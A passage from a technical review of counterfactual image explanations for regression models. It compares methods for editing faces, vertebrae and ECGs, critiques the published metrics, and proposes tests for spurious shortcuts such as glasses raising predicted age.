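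The learned spacing is tentative. The two most severe stages had fewer than 1,000 images each, and Schmidt and colleagues warn that training may be unstable for such rare stages. The evenly spaced version also produced more realistic images. The model generates images but doesn't grade them, so the gaps between stages describe changes in the images and don't show how any regressor responds.

In a row of edits captioned 0, 1, 2 and 3, the visible change between neighbouring pictures is a poor guide to how much a patient's condition has worsened. An intermediate target such as 1.5 is even harder to interpret because its meaning depends entirely on the calibration curve.

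### A lung beside the healthy vertebra

When Atad and colleagues moved the codes of two vertebrae far in the healthy direction, a lung appeared in both pictures. They interpret this as moving the vertebra up the spine. The lungs lie beside the chest vertebrae, and fractures in their data were more common in the lower back, so the classifier may use a higher position in the spine as a sign of health. This would be a spurious correlation of the incidental kind, like that between glasses and age. Atad and colleagues suggest investigating separate models for different parts of the spine, which would make position a much less useful cue.

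The lung appeared only in images decoded from codes well beyond the ordinary healthy range, where the decoder is extrapolating. The vertebra's position may therefore influence ordinary predictions less than the images suggest, and the generator may have contributed to the effect.

In another edit, the vertebra above the central one collapsed as the requested grade rose, while the central vertebra, the only one the label refers to, stayed the same. Apparently the semantic code does not cleanly separate a vertebra from its neighbours, so damage to one can affect the grade of another.

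In brain scans, the task was to predict whether a slice showed edema, the swelling that fluid causes around a tumour. The researchers took one slice at a random height from each patient's scan. Edits that added or removed edema also changed the size of the brain, which they attribute to a bias related to slice position. A slice near the top of the head shows a smaller cross-section and is probably less likely to pass through the edema, so size could help predict the label. But the two linear classifiers had AUCs of only 0.57 and 0.63, so the edits show what a weak model relies on. A more accurate model might rely on slice position much less.

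Every edit for a given task follows the same direction n, whatever the image. If position in the spine has a large weight in n, it should influence the edit of every vertebra, including those for which it is irrelevant. This makes such biases easier to notice, because a viewer can compare many edits and look for a recurring change. A gradient search in a deep network can take a different direction for each image, so a shortcut may appear in only some edits.

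### Which model these images explain

The images of Atad and colleagues explain their own linear model, which takes the semantic code as input. Ha and Bender say their work differs because it explains a regressor that takes pixels as input. If a hospital already grades fractures with a DenseNet, the appearance of a lung in these edits is no evidence that the DenseNet uses position in the spine. The DenseNet learned from the pixels and may rely on different features, including fine texture that the semantic code leaves out.

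In return, the design needs no search. The explained model can also be the one in use, if it is accurate enough. For fractures, accuracy dropped considerably (an F1 of 0.51 instead of 0.65). In *Decoding Decision Reasoning*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2024) found no loss when they used a linear model on diffusion autoencoder codes to predict which COVID-19 inpatients would die within ten days. Its AUC of 0.79 equaled that of the best of five networks applied directly to the CT slices, but the test set of about 113 patients was too small to rule out a modest difference. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* also describes a predictor built into the generator, though it is a classifier.

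A learned direction can still be used to explain an outside model if the linear model is trained to imitate it. In *DiffExplainer*, Fang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for a DenseNet classifier that predicts from CT scans whether a patient with fibrotic lung disease will die within a year. Their linear "agent" takes the semantic codes as input and agreed with the DenseNet on 96% of test cases. They moved a patient's code in the direction that raised the agent's score for death, decoded it, and ran the DenseNet on the edited slices. For one patient about whom the DenseNet had been undecided, its score for death rose from 0.25 to 0.67 and then to 0.90 as the edit grew stronger.

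Running the outside model on the edited image is the important step, because it tests whether the edit affects that model too. But this test can't reveal features the agent failed to learn, such as a texture missing from the semantic code.

The same approach could work for the age regressor. One would fit a linear function that maps semantic codes to the regressor's predicted ages, move a face's code in the direction of the fitted weights, and run the regressor on the decoded face. If the predicted age were still below 80, one could move the code further.

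### Training a decoder on the regressor's predictions

Zhao and colleagues also explain an existing regressor without a gradient search, but they train a new decoder for it. The decoder is an ordinary convolutional network rather than a diffusion model, and it takes the desired prediction and a code for the image as inputs. The method needs the regressor's predictions and training images, but not its weights or gradients.

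Their main image experiment used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each rotated by a random angle between 0 and 45 degrees, and a regressor that predicts the angle. To prepare the decoder, they replace every label with the regressor's prediction ŷ and train four networks together:

- An encoder turns the image into a short code, which has 25 numbers for the digits.
- An adversary tries to guess ŷ from this code.
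- The decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code and ŷ.
- A discriminator tries to distinguish rebuilt images from originals.

The adversary is there to make the decoder use ŷ. If the code contained the angle, the decoder could rebuild the digit from the code alone, and changing ŷ would have no effect on the picture. So the encoder and decoder minimise

L_rec − 0.5 · L_adv − L_D,

where L_rec is the reconstruction error, L_adv the adversary's error and L_D the discriminator's error. A large L_adv lowers the total, which encourages the encoder to remove whatever helps the adversary to guess the angle. When this succeeds, the adversary can do no better than guess the average prediction, as Zhao and colleagues observed in another experiment, on car prices. The digit's shape and the thickness of its strokes say little about the angle, so they can stay in the code.

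To make a counterfactual, the method encodes the image and then raises or lowers the second input in steps from the current prediction to the target. For a digit with a predicted angle of 10 degrees and a target of 45, a fifth of the way is 17 degrees. The regressor checks each decoded image, and the process stops when its prediction is within a tolerance of the target. (The published pseudocode compares the prediction with the intermediate value instead, here 17, so it could return an image that never reached 45. The accompanying text describes the check against the target.)

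In the edited digits, the handwriting stayed recognisable as the angle changed. In one test, the target was 0.2 above the original prediction on a normalised scale. The edits reached it 90.3% of the time, and each took 0.044 seconds on a desktop processor, excluding training. Gradient descent in the latent space of a variational autoencoder succeeded 84.2% of the time and took 5.8 seconds per edit. Zhao and colleagues divided the angles into 20 bins to test two methods designed for classifiers, which succeeded 75.3% and 65.3% of the time.

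They concede that their edits are not sparse, since changing a latent input can alter many pixels. But their sparsity figures are hard to use. They define sparsity as the sum of the absolute pixel changes and proximity as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so sparsity can't be smaller than proximity for any edit. Yet for the gradient method they report an average sparsity of 0.090 and an average proximity of 2.170, so at least one of the two must be on a different scale from the one they describe.

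The more serious limitation is that the decoder may add glasses to an older face even if the regressor ignores them. Training on matched pairs of faces would have the same limitation, but the adversary makes the error more likely. If glasses help the adversary guess the predicted age, training pushes the encoder to remove them from the code, and the decoder has to infer from the requested age whether to draw them. The final check with the regressor would not expose the error, because the wrinkles in the same edit would be enough to raise the prediction. The experiment with digits could not reveal this problem because Zhao and colleagues chose the angles at random, so no other feature of the handwriting correlated with them.

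## Measuring whether the edits are valid, realistic and small

Nobody knows what a particular 20-year-old will look like at 80, so there is no correct picture to compare an age edit with. Ha and Bender therefore scored their edited faces with five indirect measures, most of which come from work on classifiers. They also tested both their methods on synthetic images for which the correct edit is known, as Zhao and colleagues did with rotated digits.

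### Red squares with a known answer

Each synthetic image is 64 × 64 pixels. It has a uniform background somewhere between black and white, an 8 × 8 square in some shade of red with a grey border, and a little random noise. The regressor predicts how red the square is. The target is the opposite shade, so the edit should make a dark red square bright or a bright red square dark, and change nothing else.

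In the table, the square error is the average difference between the square's actual redness and the target, and the background error is the average change in the background's colour. FID measures realism, and lower is better for all three.

| Measure | AC-RE | Diff-AE-RE |
|---|---|---|
| Square error | 0.13 | 0.167 |
| Background error | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| FID | 38.1 | 121.9 |

AC-RE did better throughout. Ha and Bender attribute Diff-AE-RE's high FID to its loss of the noise pattern.

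Even AC-RE's square error is surprisingly large, though. Its squares miss the target colour by 0.13 on average. If colours run from 0 to 1 and the regressor's predictions for the final images are still within the tolerance of 0.05 of the target, those predictions must be wrong by at least 0.08 on average. For Diff-AE-RE, the minimum is 0.117. Either the regressor was already inaccurate on unedited squares, or the search exploited its errors. The regressor's average error on unedited squares would help to decide between these explanations, but Ha and Bender don't report it.

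### The scores for the age edits

The five measures for faces are:

- Oracle MAE, the average absolute difference between the regressor's prediction for an edited face and that of an oracle, a second, separately trained regressor.
- FID, the difference between the overall statistics of the edited faces and those of the originals.
- Face verification accuracy (FVA), the percentage of edited faces that a face recognition network matches to the original person.
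- Face similarity (FS), the average similarity of the two faces according to the same network.
- Mean number of attributes changed (MNAC), the average number of CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes that differ between the original and the edit, according to a classifier.

The table compares Ha and Bender's scores with those that Jeanneret and colleagues list for methods that explain an age classifier, also on CelebA-HQ. Higher is better for FVA and FS, and lower is better for the others. STEEX is an older method that combines a generative adversarial network with a map of the image's regions.

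| Measure | AC-RE | Diff-AE-RE | ACE (ℓ1) | ACE (ℓ2) | DiME | STEEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle MAE | 0.260 | 0.184 | – | – | – | – |
| FID | 30.9 | 26.7 | 5.31 | 16.4 | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| FVA | 93.1% | 80.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| FS | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.809 | 0.774 | 0.660 | – |
| MNAC | 2.68 | 3.61 | 1.53 | 1.92 | 2.10 | 5.63 |

Ha and Bender claim that their methods perform similarly to classifier-based ones, but their table takes its scores for the classifier-based methods from the wrong experiment. Jeanneret and colleagues obtained the ACE scores, for example, on CelebA, with 128 × 128 pixel images and a different classifier. Even taken at face value, the table hardly supports the claim for FID, because the ACE scores of 1.45 and 2.08 are 13 to 21 times lower than Ha and Bender's.

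With the CelebA-HQ scores, the gap in FID shrinks to a factor of about 1.6 to 6, but AC-RE no longer appears sparser than ACE. AC-RE changed 2.68 attributes, which is fewer than the 2.94 and 3.20 that ACE changed on CelebA but more than the 1.53 and 1.92 that ACE changed on CelebA-HQ.

So "similar" is a fair description of some comparisons with older methods. AC-RE is close to DiME on the two face recognition measures, and Diff-AE-RE has almost the same FID as STEEX. ACE, the method that AC-RE adapts, scores better than both regression methods on every measure they share.

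Ha and Bender attribute their higher FID to how far the edits must go to reach such distant targets. This is plausible and easy to test by running AC-RE with a series of closer targets, down to the predicted age at which the classifier switches between "young" and "old". If the explanation is right, the FID should fall towards ACE's as the target gets closer.

### What a second regressor can confirm

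Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) proposed the oracle score in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, after finding that existing measures often scored tiny adversarial changes better than convincing edits. They train a second classifier and count the edits that both classifiers assign to the same class. An adversarial pattern mostly exploits the quirks of one network, so it should have little effect on another, but a real visible change, such as added wrinkles, should affect both.

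For N edited images x′_i, a regressor f and an oracle o, the regression version is

Oracle MAE = (1/N) · Σ_i |f(x′_i) − o(x′_i)|.

Ha and Bender used a DenseNet for the oracle too, but trained all of its layers, because two networks with the same frozen layers could share the same weaknesses.

If 1 on the scale stands for 100 years, the regressor and the oracle disagree by an average of 26 years on AC-RE's edits and 18 years on Diff-AE-RE's, roughly five and four times the tolerance. Suppose both networks predict 20 for the original face, the edit raises the regressor's prediction to 75, and the oracle's prediction is lower by the average disagreement. The oracle's prediction then rises to 49 with AC-RE and 57 with Diff-AE-RE, which is about half and two-thirds of the regressor's 55-year change. On this reading, a good part of each edit changes both networks' predictions, but a sizeable part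 affects only the regressor, which the search attacked.

However, the two networks would also disagree on unedited photographs, and Ha and Bender don't say by how much. If each is wrong by five years on average, their average disagreement could be up to ten years. It may be larger for faces near 10 or 80, since the training data probably contains few of them. Diff-AE-RE's 18 years should therefore be compared with the disagreement on real faces of about the target age. If that were 15 years, 18 would be excellent, but if it were 5, most of the 18 would need another explanation.

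Absolute differences also don't show whether the oracle's prediction moved in the right direction. A more informative number would be the oracle's change as a share of the regressor's,

(o(x′) − o(x)) / (f(x′) − f(x)),

which is 0.53 for AC-RE and 0.67 for Diff-AE-RE in the example above.

Hvilshøj and colleagues caution that an adversarial attack may work on both networks and that the score may reflect the oracle more than the model. A shortcut that both networks have learned is a bigger problem for the age regressor. If both learned from photographs in which older people wear glasses more often, adding glasses will raise both predictions. Agreement between the networks is therefore evidence that the edit isn't adversarial, but not that it shows a real sign of age.

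An oracle can also rank methods wrongly, as Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues found in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*. They simulated brain scans in which they could deform one small region and leave everything else identical. They then used two generators, MACAW and HVAE, to add the deformation. Both generators model causes and effects in the data and don't explain a trained model. An oracle detected the deformation in 98.0% of MACAW's images and 83.9% of HVAE's, but comparing the outputs with the correct images showed that HVAE was better overall. It usually added the deformation more accurately, and it disturbed the rest of the brain less.

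Their comparison splits an edit into two parts. Let z be the correct change to the pixels and z̃ the actual change. The effectiveness E and the amplification A are

E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖², A = √(‖z̃‖² − E² · ‖z‖²).

E measures how much of the intended change took place, and A measures the size of any other change. If the correct change is (4, 0) and the actual change is (3, 2), E is 0.75 and A is 2. The same calculation would work for the red squares, since their correct edit is also known.

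Using several oracles reduces dependence on any one. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a check with six independently trained classifiers that differ in architecture, training method and resolution. The classifiers ranked the editing methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. For the age regressor, the best additional oracles would be age models trained on other collections of photographs, because these are less likely to share its shortcuts.

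### FID when the faces are supposed to change

FID stands for Fréchet Inception Distance. A network called Inception turns each image into a vector of features. If μ_1 and Σ_1 are the mean and covariance of these vectors for the originals, and μ_2 and Σ_2 those for the edits, then

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^½).

With a single feature, the FID reduces to (μ_1 − μ_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature responds to wrinkles, and its mean is 2 for the originals and 5 for the edits, with the same standard deviation in both. The FID is then 9, even if every edited face could pass for a photograph.

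Ha and Bender's edits are meant to change the composition of the whole collection, turning the "young" faces into faces with a predicted age of around 75 and all the others into faces of around 15. Even perfect edits would therefore raise the FID. The red squares largely avoid this problem because dark and bright squares swap places, which can leave the overall mix of colours mostly unchanged.

Comparing the edits towards 80 with real photographs of people aged about 80, instead of with the young originals, could separate poor realism from intended ageing. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the FID scores of 30.9 and 26.7 reflects unrealistic images. However, Diff-AE-RE has a lower FID than AC-RE even though it changes the faces more, which should raise its score. This supports Ha and Bender's view that Diff-AE-RE's edits are more realistic.

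FID can also be misleadingly low. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that methods that barely change the image may get good scores. They also note that a generator could score well by ignoring the original and producing realistic images of other things. For a face image, these could be realistic faces of other people.

To reduce the advantage that FID gives to methods with masks, Jeanneret and colleagues split the dataset in two and compare the edits from one part with the real images in the other, a measure they call sFID. On CelebA-HQ, the change from FID to sFID raised the score of ACE's ℓ1 version from 5.31 to 21.7, its ℓ2 version from 16.4 to 28.2, and DiME from 18.7 to 27.8. The ℓ1 version's large lead shrank considerably, and the ℓ2 version fell slightly behind DiME. Some of the increase may come from the smaller number of images in each comparison, which tends to raise FID. An sFID for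 AC-RE would be useful, because AC-RE also uses a mask.

### Identity and attributes

FVA and FS are computed with a face recognition network, which turns each face into a vector. FS is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and the edit. A higher FS means the faces are more alike, although Ha and Bender call it a distance, as do Jeanneret and colleagues. For FVA, the two faces count as the same person if their similarity is above 0.5.

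FVA depends only on whether similarity passes a threshold, so methods with nearly the same FVA can differ widely in FS. When Jeanneret and colleagues edited smiles on CelebA, DiME and ACE had FVAs of 98.3% and 99.9%, but their FS was 0.729 and 0.874. FS averages 0.265 for random pairs of faces and is 1 for identical images. AC-RE's 0.666 is a little over halfway between these values, and Diff-AE-RE's 0.599 is a little under. Diff-AE-RE's FVA of 80.1% means that about one edited face in five no longer counts as the same person.

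An age edit should cause some of this loss. Ha and Bender point out that ageing changes the structure of the face and the colour of the skin, and that the network's features respond to these changes. A method that aged a face perfectly would therefore score lower than one that produced an adversarial example, which would score close to 1. Comparing real photographs of the same film actor at 25 and at 75 could provide a baseline for how much of the drop is due to ordinary ageing.

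MNAC has a similar flaw, because an edit that ages a face by 60 years should change CelebA's "young" attribute and several others, such as grey hair, bags under the eyes and a double chin.

MNAC can also reward a method for missing shortcuts. Jeanneret and colleagues imagine one method that exposes every spurious correlation in a classifier and another that changes only the main feature. The second gets the better MNAC, even though counterfactuals are meant to expose such correlations. They propose the correlation difference as a remedy. For the edited attribute q and every other attribute a, let c_qa be the correlation between their labels in the dataset, and c′_qa the correlation between their changes in the edits. The measure is the sum of |c_qa − c′_qa| over all attributes, so it is low when attributes change together in the edits as much as they occur together in the data.

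DiME's smile edits had a correlation difference of 2.30, hardly better than the 2.36 of DiVE, a method that edits the code of a variational autoencoder, even though DiME's MNAC was 3.72 and DiVE's was 4.63. But the correlation difference also has a weakness, because it favors edits that reproduce the dataset's correlations, whether or not the examined model uses them. A generator could score well by adding glasses to every old face because the two often occur together in its training data.

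A breakdown by attribute would be more useful for finding shortcuts than any average. Hvilshøj and colleagues' label variation score provides one by using a separate classifier for each attribute and measuring how much its predicted probabilities shift between the original and the edit. In their example, when an edit adds make-up to a face, the probability of lipstick may reasonably change, but the probability of a smile should not. Ha and Bender report that Diff-AE-RE frequently added glasses, and reporting the share of edits that did so would make this finding more precise.

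### Success rates and unedited controls

All of these scores are hard to interpret without the share of searches that succeeded, because averages over successful edits alone favour a method that fails on difficult faces. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiVE, with its original settings, changed the predicted class for only 44.6% of faces in the smile task, with an FVA of 97.3%. When they gave the search more steps, the success rate rose to 92.0% and the FVA dropped to 73.4%.

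Success also depends on the model being examined. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the same procedure changed the predicted class for 99% of images with one classifier and 45% with another. The equivalent for a regressor is the percentage of final images whose predictions are within the tolerance, along with the average distance between prediction and target. Ha and Bender don't report either number.

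The remaining scores would be easier to interpret alongside the FID, FS and MNAC of control images, which are made with the target set to the current prediction. For example, part of Diff-AE-RE's low face similarity may come from its loss of fine detail rather than from the change in age.

### Regressors of known heartbeat features

In *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024) explained regressors that predict something measurable, which let them know the right edit without synthetic data. Their inputs are electrocardiograms (ECGs), signals that record the heart's electrical activity, not images. Their generator is StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, not a diffusion model. But the design would work for images too.

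Each normal heartbeat on an ECG has a small P wave, a sharp spike that contains the R wave, and a broader T wave. The researchers trained six regressors. Three predicted the heights of these waves. The other three predicted the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the spike), the time between beats, and how much that time varies. For each regressor, the generator produced edits that raised the prediction and edits that lowered it, without a specific target value. Separate software then measured the waves in the original and edited ECGs.

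If a model predicts the height of the T wave, an edit that raises its prediction should make the T wave taller. The edits did this, and those for the other five models also produced the expected changes in both directions. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a published abstract of the same work, reports that every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) in paired t-tests, which compare each recording with its edited version.

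A significant result means the average change is unlikely to be chance, but with enough recordings even a tiny change is significant. A stricter test would check whether raising the predicted height by 0.1 millivolts makes the measured wave 0.1 millivolts taller and leaves the other five features unchanged. The right edit is known only if the regressor has learned its feature, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model, or one that relies on artefacts, may lead to edits that contradict medical knowledge. Outsiders can't fully repeat the study because the measuring software is proprietary. All the authors work for or founded the company Medical AI.

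Jang and colleagues also explained a regressor that predicts blood potassium levels, for which cardiologists know the typical signs. Edits towards high potassium had taller T waves, longer PR intervals and wider spikes, as expected. Other known signs, such as abnormally slow rhythms, did not appear. To fix this, they suggest more varied data and a model that generalises better, though the generator could also be responsible for the missing signs.

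An equivalent for images would be a regressor that predicts the height of a vertebra in pixels, or the distance between a person's eyes. One could then measure that height or distance directly in the edited image. This would test the methods on realistic images, unlike the red squares.

### Which method to use

AC-RE is better for a regressor that may depend on colour or fine texture. Diff-AE-RE is better for changes in shape or added objects such as glasses, provided there is a diffusion autoencoder for that kind of image or enough data to train one. It makes sense to run both when looking for unknown shortcuts.

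Atad and colleagues' fixed direction is the simplest option if a linear model on semantic codes is accurate enough to use in practice. Zhao and colleagues' decoder suits a regressor whose gradients are unavailable, though the regressor may ignore some of the features the decoder adds. To make thousands of edits, it may be worth adapting a faster classifier method, such as MaskDiME or FiRe, and testing it on the red squares first.

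## Finding a suspected shortcut and testing it

Most age edits change several features at once, so finding a shortcut takes a search for suspects, followed by a separate test of each one:

1. Edit many images, each towards several target values.
2. Compare the edits for neighbouring targets and note what changes from one to the next.
3. List the features that recur across images and should not affect the prediction.
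4. Add or remove one of these features directly, leave everything else in the image alone, and measure how far the prediction moves.

The first three steps only produce hypotheses. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which covers classifiers, a change to a non-causal feature "might indicate" a shortcut. Ideally, each counterfactual would change a single concept, and a set of them would reveal everything the model uses. Closely spaced targets bring a regressor's edits nearer to this ideal.

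Some suspected shortcuts are hard to recognise from the edits. When ACE edited faces from "young" to "old", it put dark patches on the chins of some women, which a viewer could easily dismiss as a flaw in the image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age in photographs of men. If that is right, adding a beard to a man's photograph should raise the classifier's score for "old". Subject knowledge also helps. For example, a viewer needs to know some anatomy to connect the lung in Atad and colleagues' edits with a vertebra's position in the spine.

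### One face at five target ages

Ha and Bender carried out the first two steps on a face with a predicted age of 20. They ran both of their methods with targets of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80, starting from the original photograph each time.

| Target | AC-RE | Diff-AE-RE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smoother skin, mostly around the eyes and eyebrows | Darker, rounder eyes, darker hair and skin, slimmer neck, darker picture overall |
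| 20 | Minor changes from the refinement stage | No change |
| 40 | Darker skin with more texture, mostly around the eyes and eyebrows | An earring, a different smile and nose, slight changes to the lips and neck |
| 60 | Changes around the eyes, stronger smile lines, darker skin | Further changes to the smile and nose, a different jaw and neck, thinner hair, more wrinkles |
| 80 | As for 60 | Thinner lips and eyebrows, rounder chin, wider neck, no second row of teeth |

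The predicted ages are less evenly spaced than the targets. If each search stopped at the edge of the tolerance, the predicted ages were about 15, 20, 35, 55 and 75. In that case, the edit towards 10 moved the prediction by only five years, while the predictions for the 40 and 60 edits were twenty years apart.

Ha and Bender conclude that the features the regressor uses depend on the region of the predicted value. They may well be right, but a regressor without this dependence could produce a similar series. For example, if it always added eight years for an earring and twelve for thin hair, whatever the age of the face, the edits for 40 and 60 would still differ, because an edit can add an earring only once and a search with a higher target would have to change other features. Adding the same earring to faces with predicted ages of 20, 40 and 60 would help to test their conclusion. If the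 predictions change by different amounts, the effect of the earring depends on the region.

Another age model provides some evidence for a real dependence. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), giving a child more hair seemed to raise the predicted age considerably, whereas Diff-AE-RE thinned the hair when raising the predicted age from 40 to 60. So more hair may raise the prediction at one age and lower it at another. The evidence is weak because the models differ and the hair edits also slightly changed the child's face.

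Ha and Bender call the earring the main change between 20 and 40, and they think it strongly suggests a spurious feature. Earrings also appeared in many of their other edits, so it is reasonable to suspect them. But the edit for 40 also changed the smile and nose, and they report no direct test of earrings. One could erase the earring from the edited face and run the regressor again. A drop in the prediction from 35 to 34 would mean the earring had little effect, while a drop to 25 would mean it accounted for most of the change.

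### The glasses test

Ha and Bender tested glasses directly because Diff-AE-RE frequently added them to make a young face old. They masked the area around the eyes in a subset of the CelebA-HQ validation faces and repainted it with the online image editor getimg.ai, using the prompt "a person wearing glasses". The regressor predicted higher ages for the repainted faces than for the originals. The increase was seven years on average, at least about five, and eleven for one face. The effect seemed stronger for men, which they suggest may reflect a bias in the training data.

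The test compares the regressor's predictions for the same face with and without glasses. The regressor is typically wrong by about five years, but any error that affects both versions equally cancels out in the subtraction. The image editor had no access to the regressor, so it could not have tuned the glasses to exploit the regressor's weaknesses. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the regressor or the generator was responsible for the glasses in the original edits.

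If a full Diff-AE-RE edit raises the predicted age from 20 to 75 and the glasses contribute seven of those years, they account for only about an eighth of the change.

Ha and Bender don't state how many faces they edited, so it is hard to judge how precise the average is or whether the difference between men and women is due to chance. They also report no control edit. The editor repainted everything inside the mask, including skin near the eyes, where AC-RE made many of its changes when it raised the predicted age. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editing relies on correlations in the generator's training data, so even minor edits can produce spurious changes. If the editor had learned from photographs in which older people wore glasses more often, it may have drawn slightly older skin around the frames, which would account for some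 of the seven years.

The link between glasses and age may also be real, even among children. In the photographs of minors examined in *Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (2020), glasses were most common at ages 9, 10, 11 and 17. A regressor that minimises squared error should predict the average age of people who look like the person in the photograph, and glasses can legitimately shift that average.

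For example, suppose a face could equally well belong to a 40-year-old or a 50-year-old, and that 30% of 40-year-olds and 50% of 50-year-olds wear glasses. Among such faces with glasses, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%, belong to 50-year-olds, so the best prediction is 46.3 years. Among those without glasses, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or 41.7%, do, so the best prediction is 44.2 years. A perfectly trained regressor would therefore add about two years for the glasses. It would add more if the rest of the face left more doubt about the person's age.

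A seven-year shift means that a person can raise their predicted age by putting on glasses, but it doesn't prove that the regressor gives glasses more weight than the data justify.

Other age models respond differently, so the seven-year change is a finding about Ha and Bender's regressor, not about age estimation in general. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, removing glasses had only a minor effect on the predicted age, with no clear direction, while greying the hair raised it considerably. The study of minors found a mild association between glasses and the size of Microsoft Azure's errors, but found no influencing factors for Amazon Rekognition.

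### A stronger version of the test

Real photographs of the same people with and without glasses avoid the problem of repainted skin. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, used 16,677 such pairs in its evaluation of six age estimation algorithms. The photographs came from border crossings and showed 9,181 people aged 14 to 36. NIST compared the errors in the estimated ages rather than the estimates themselves, so any difference in a person's true age between the two photographs cancels out.

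The direction of the effect varied across algorithms. Two overestimated age more when people wore glasses, and a third did so only for women. A fourth overestimated age more without glasses, and the remaining two tended to underestimate the age of people wearing them. None of the average differences reached two years. Ha and Bender's seven-year difference is much larger. This is a good reason to check how much the repainting contributed, although their regressor may depend more on glasses.

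Without paired photographs, one can make two edited versions of each face, using the same mask, image editor and settings. One version has glasses, and the other is a control in which the editor repaints the same area without adding any. The effect of glasses on face i is then

D_i = f(x_i with glasses) − f(x_i control),

where f is the regressor's prediction. Suppose the prediction is 30 for the original, 33 for the control and 37 for the version with glasses. Comparing the glasses with the original gives seven years, but three of them come from the repainting, so D_i is only four.

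The control can't rule out that the word "glasses" in the prompt made the editor draw older skin. One way to check is to paste a fixed drawing of thin frames onto the original photograph. The result looks less realistic, but everything else in the photograph, including the skin between and around the frames, stays the same. Another check is to remove glasses from people who wear them. If glasses raise the prediction, removing them should lower it by a similar amount.

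The number of faces needed depends on how much the effect varies between them. If s is the standard deviation of the D_i and n the number of faces, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about

1.96 · s / √n

on either side. With s = 4 years, which is only a guess until a small pilot measures it, an interval of plus or minus one year requires 62 faces. Comparing men with women is harder, because both averages are uncertain. Estimating the difference between them to within one year requires 123 faces in each group.

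The effect is worth reporting separately for each age band, since glasses might add ten years to the predicted age at 25 and nothing at 70. With five age bands for each sex, 62 faces per group comes to 620 faces. CelebA-HQ has no recorded ages, so its faces would have to be sorted by predicted age, or the test would need a dataset that records age. The test faces should also be different from the ones that raised the suspicion. Diff-AE-RE may have added glasses to the faces where they raise the prediction most, in which case testing on those faces would exaggerate the average effect.

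### How a class threshold can hide a shift

In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CelebA to classify faces as young or old, then changed individual attributes with StarGAN, a generative adversarial network for editing images. Glasses had almost no effect. When the researchers added them to a young man and a young woman, the network still classified both as young. Grey hair changed the man's class but not the woman's.

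They also estimated the probability of sufficiency, which here is the probability that a face classified as "young" and lacking a feature is reclassified as "old" when the feature is added. It was 0.318 for grey hair and only 0.002 for glasses. Their counts for the grey hair test suggest that they had roughly 1,450 young-looking faces without glasses, so 0.002 corresponds to about three faces.

The classifier may make little use of glasses, since it is a different model from Ha and Bender's. But counting class changes can also miss a large shift in the prediction. Suppose a regressor adds seven years for glasses, and someone turns it into a classifier by labelling predicted ages of 50 or more "old". Ten faces have predicted ages of 22, 25, 27, 30, 31, 34, 36, 38, 41 and 45. With glasses, only the last one crosses the threshold, at 52. Anyone who tested only the faces at 25 and 30 would conclude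 that glasses have no effect, although every prediction rose by seven years. If grey hair adds 20 years, about three times as much as glasses, it changes the class of seven times as many faces.

Something similar may have happened in Bjøru and colleagues' classifier, but this is an inference because they report classes and not the underlying scores. One of their examples supports it. They made a young woman's face older without adding glasses or grey hair, and the classifier still classified her as young. When the older face also had glasses, it classified her as old. This would be expected if the ageing had brought her score close to the threshold and the glasses had pushed it over.

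Grey hair also changed the class of 81% of the men with glasses, compared with 56% of the men without. A hidden shift could also explain this difference, but only 43 of the men wore glasses, and they may already have looked older.

StarGAN may have cancelled out part of the effect of glasses. It learned from labels that divide people into young and old, and Bjøru and colleagues note that when it keeps a face "young", it can make a person who is close to old look younger. These are the faces most likely to change class if glasses add a few years. Recording the classifier's score before the threshold would show how much the glasses matter.

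Their causal model also shows why a test of glasses has to hold age fixed. In the model, growing older makes glasses and grey hair more likely, but putting on glasses doesn't make anyone older. For the woman above, the estimated probability that the classifier would call her old if she were old is 0.121, which is the probability that she would then have glasses, grey hair or both. If the attributes are treated as independent, ageing her adds neither, and the probability is 0. Both numbers measure the effect of changing her age, not the effect of changing only her glasses.

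### Adding or removing a known shortcut

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024) use their method FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, to add a suspected shortcut to an image or remove it. They measure how much a classifier's confidence changes instead of counting how often its predicted class changes.

Suppose a classifier detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and someone suspects that it relies on pacemakers. A second classifier, trained to recognise pacemakers, guides a diffusion model to remove the pacemaker from each X-ray. The heart classifier is applied only after the editing, to both the original and the edited X-ray, and the difference between its two outputs measures how much it relies on the pacemaker.

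Like MaskDiME, FastDiME computes its guiding gradients on a one-step estimate of the clean image. In the second half of the process, it restricts changes to a mask of the regions that differ most from the original. It edited 1,000 faces in 46 minutes, while DiME took just over 12 hours, so a test on hundreds of images is practical with FastDiME.

The preprint of *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) defines two measures. If x_i is an original image, x_i^c is its edited version and f is the classifier's confidence, then

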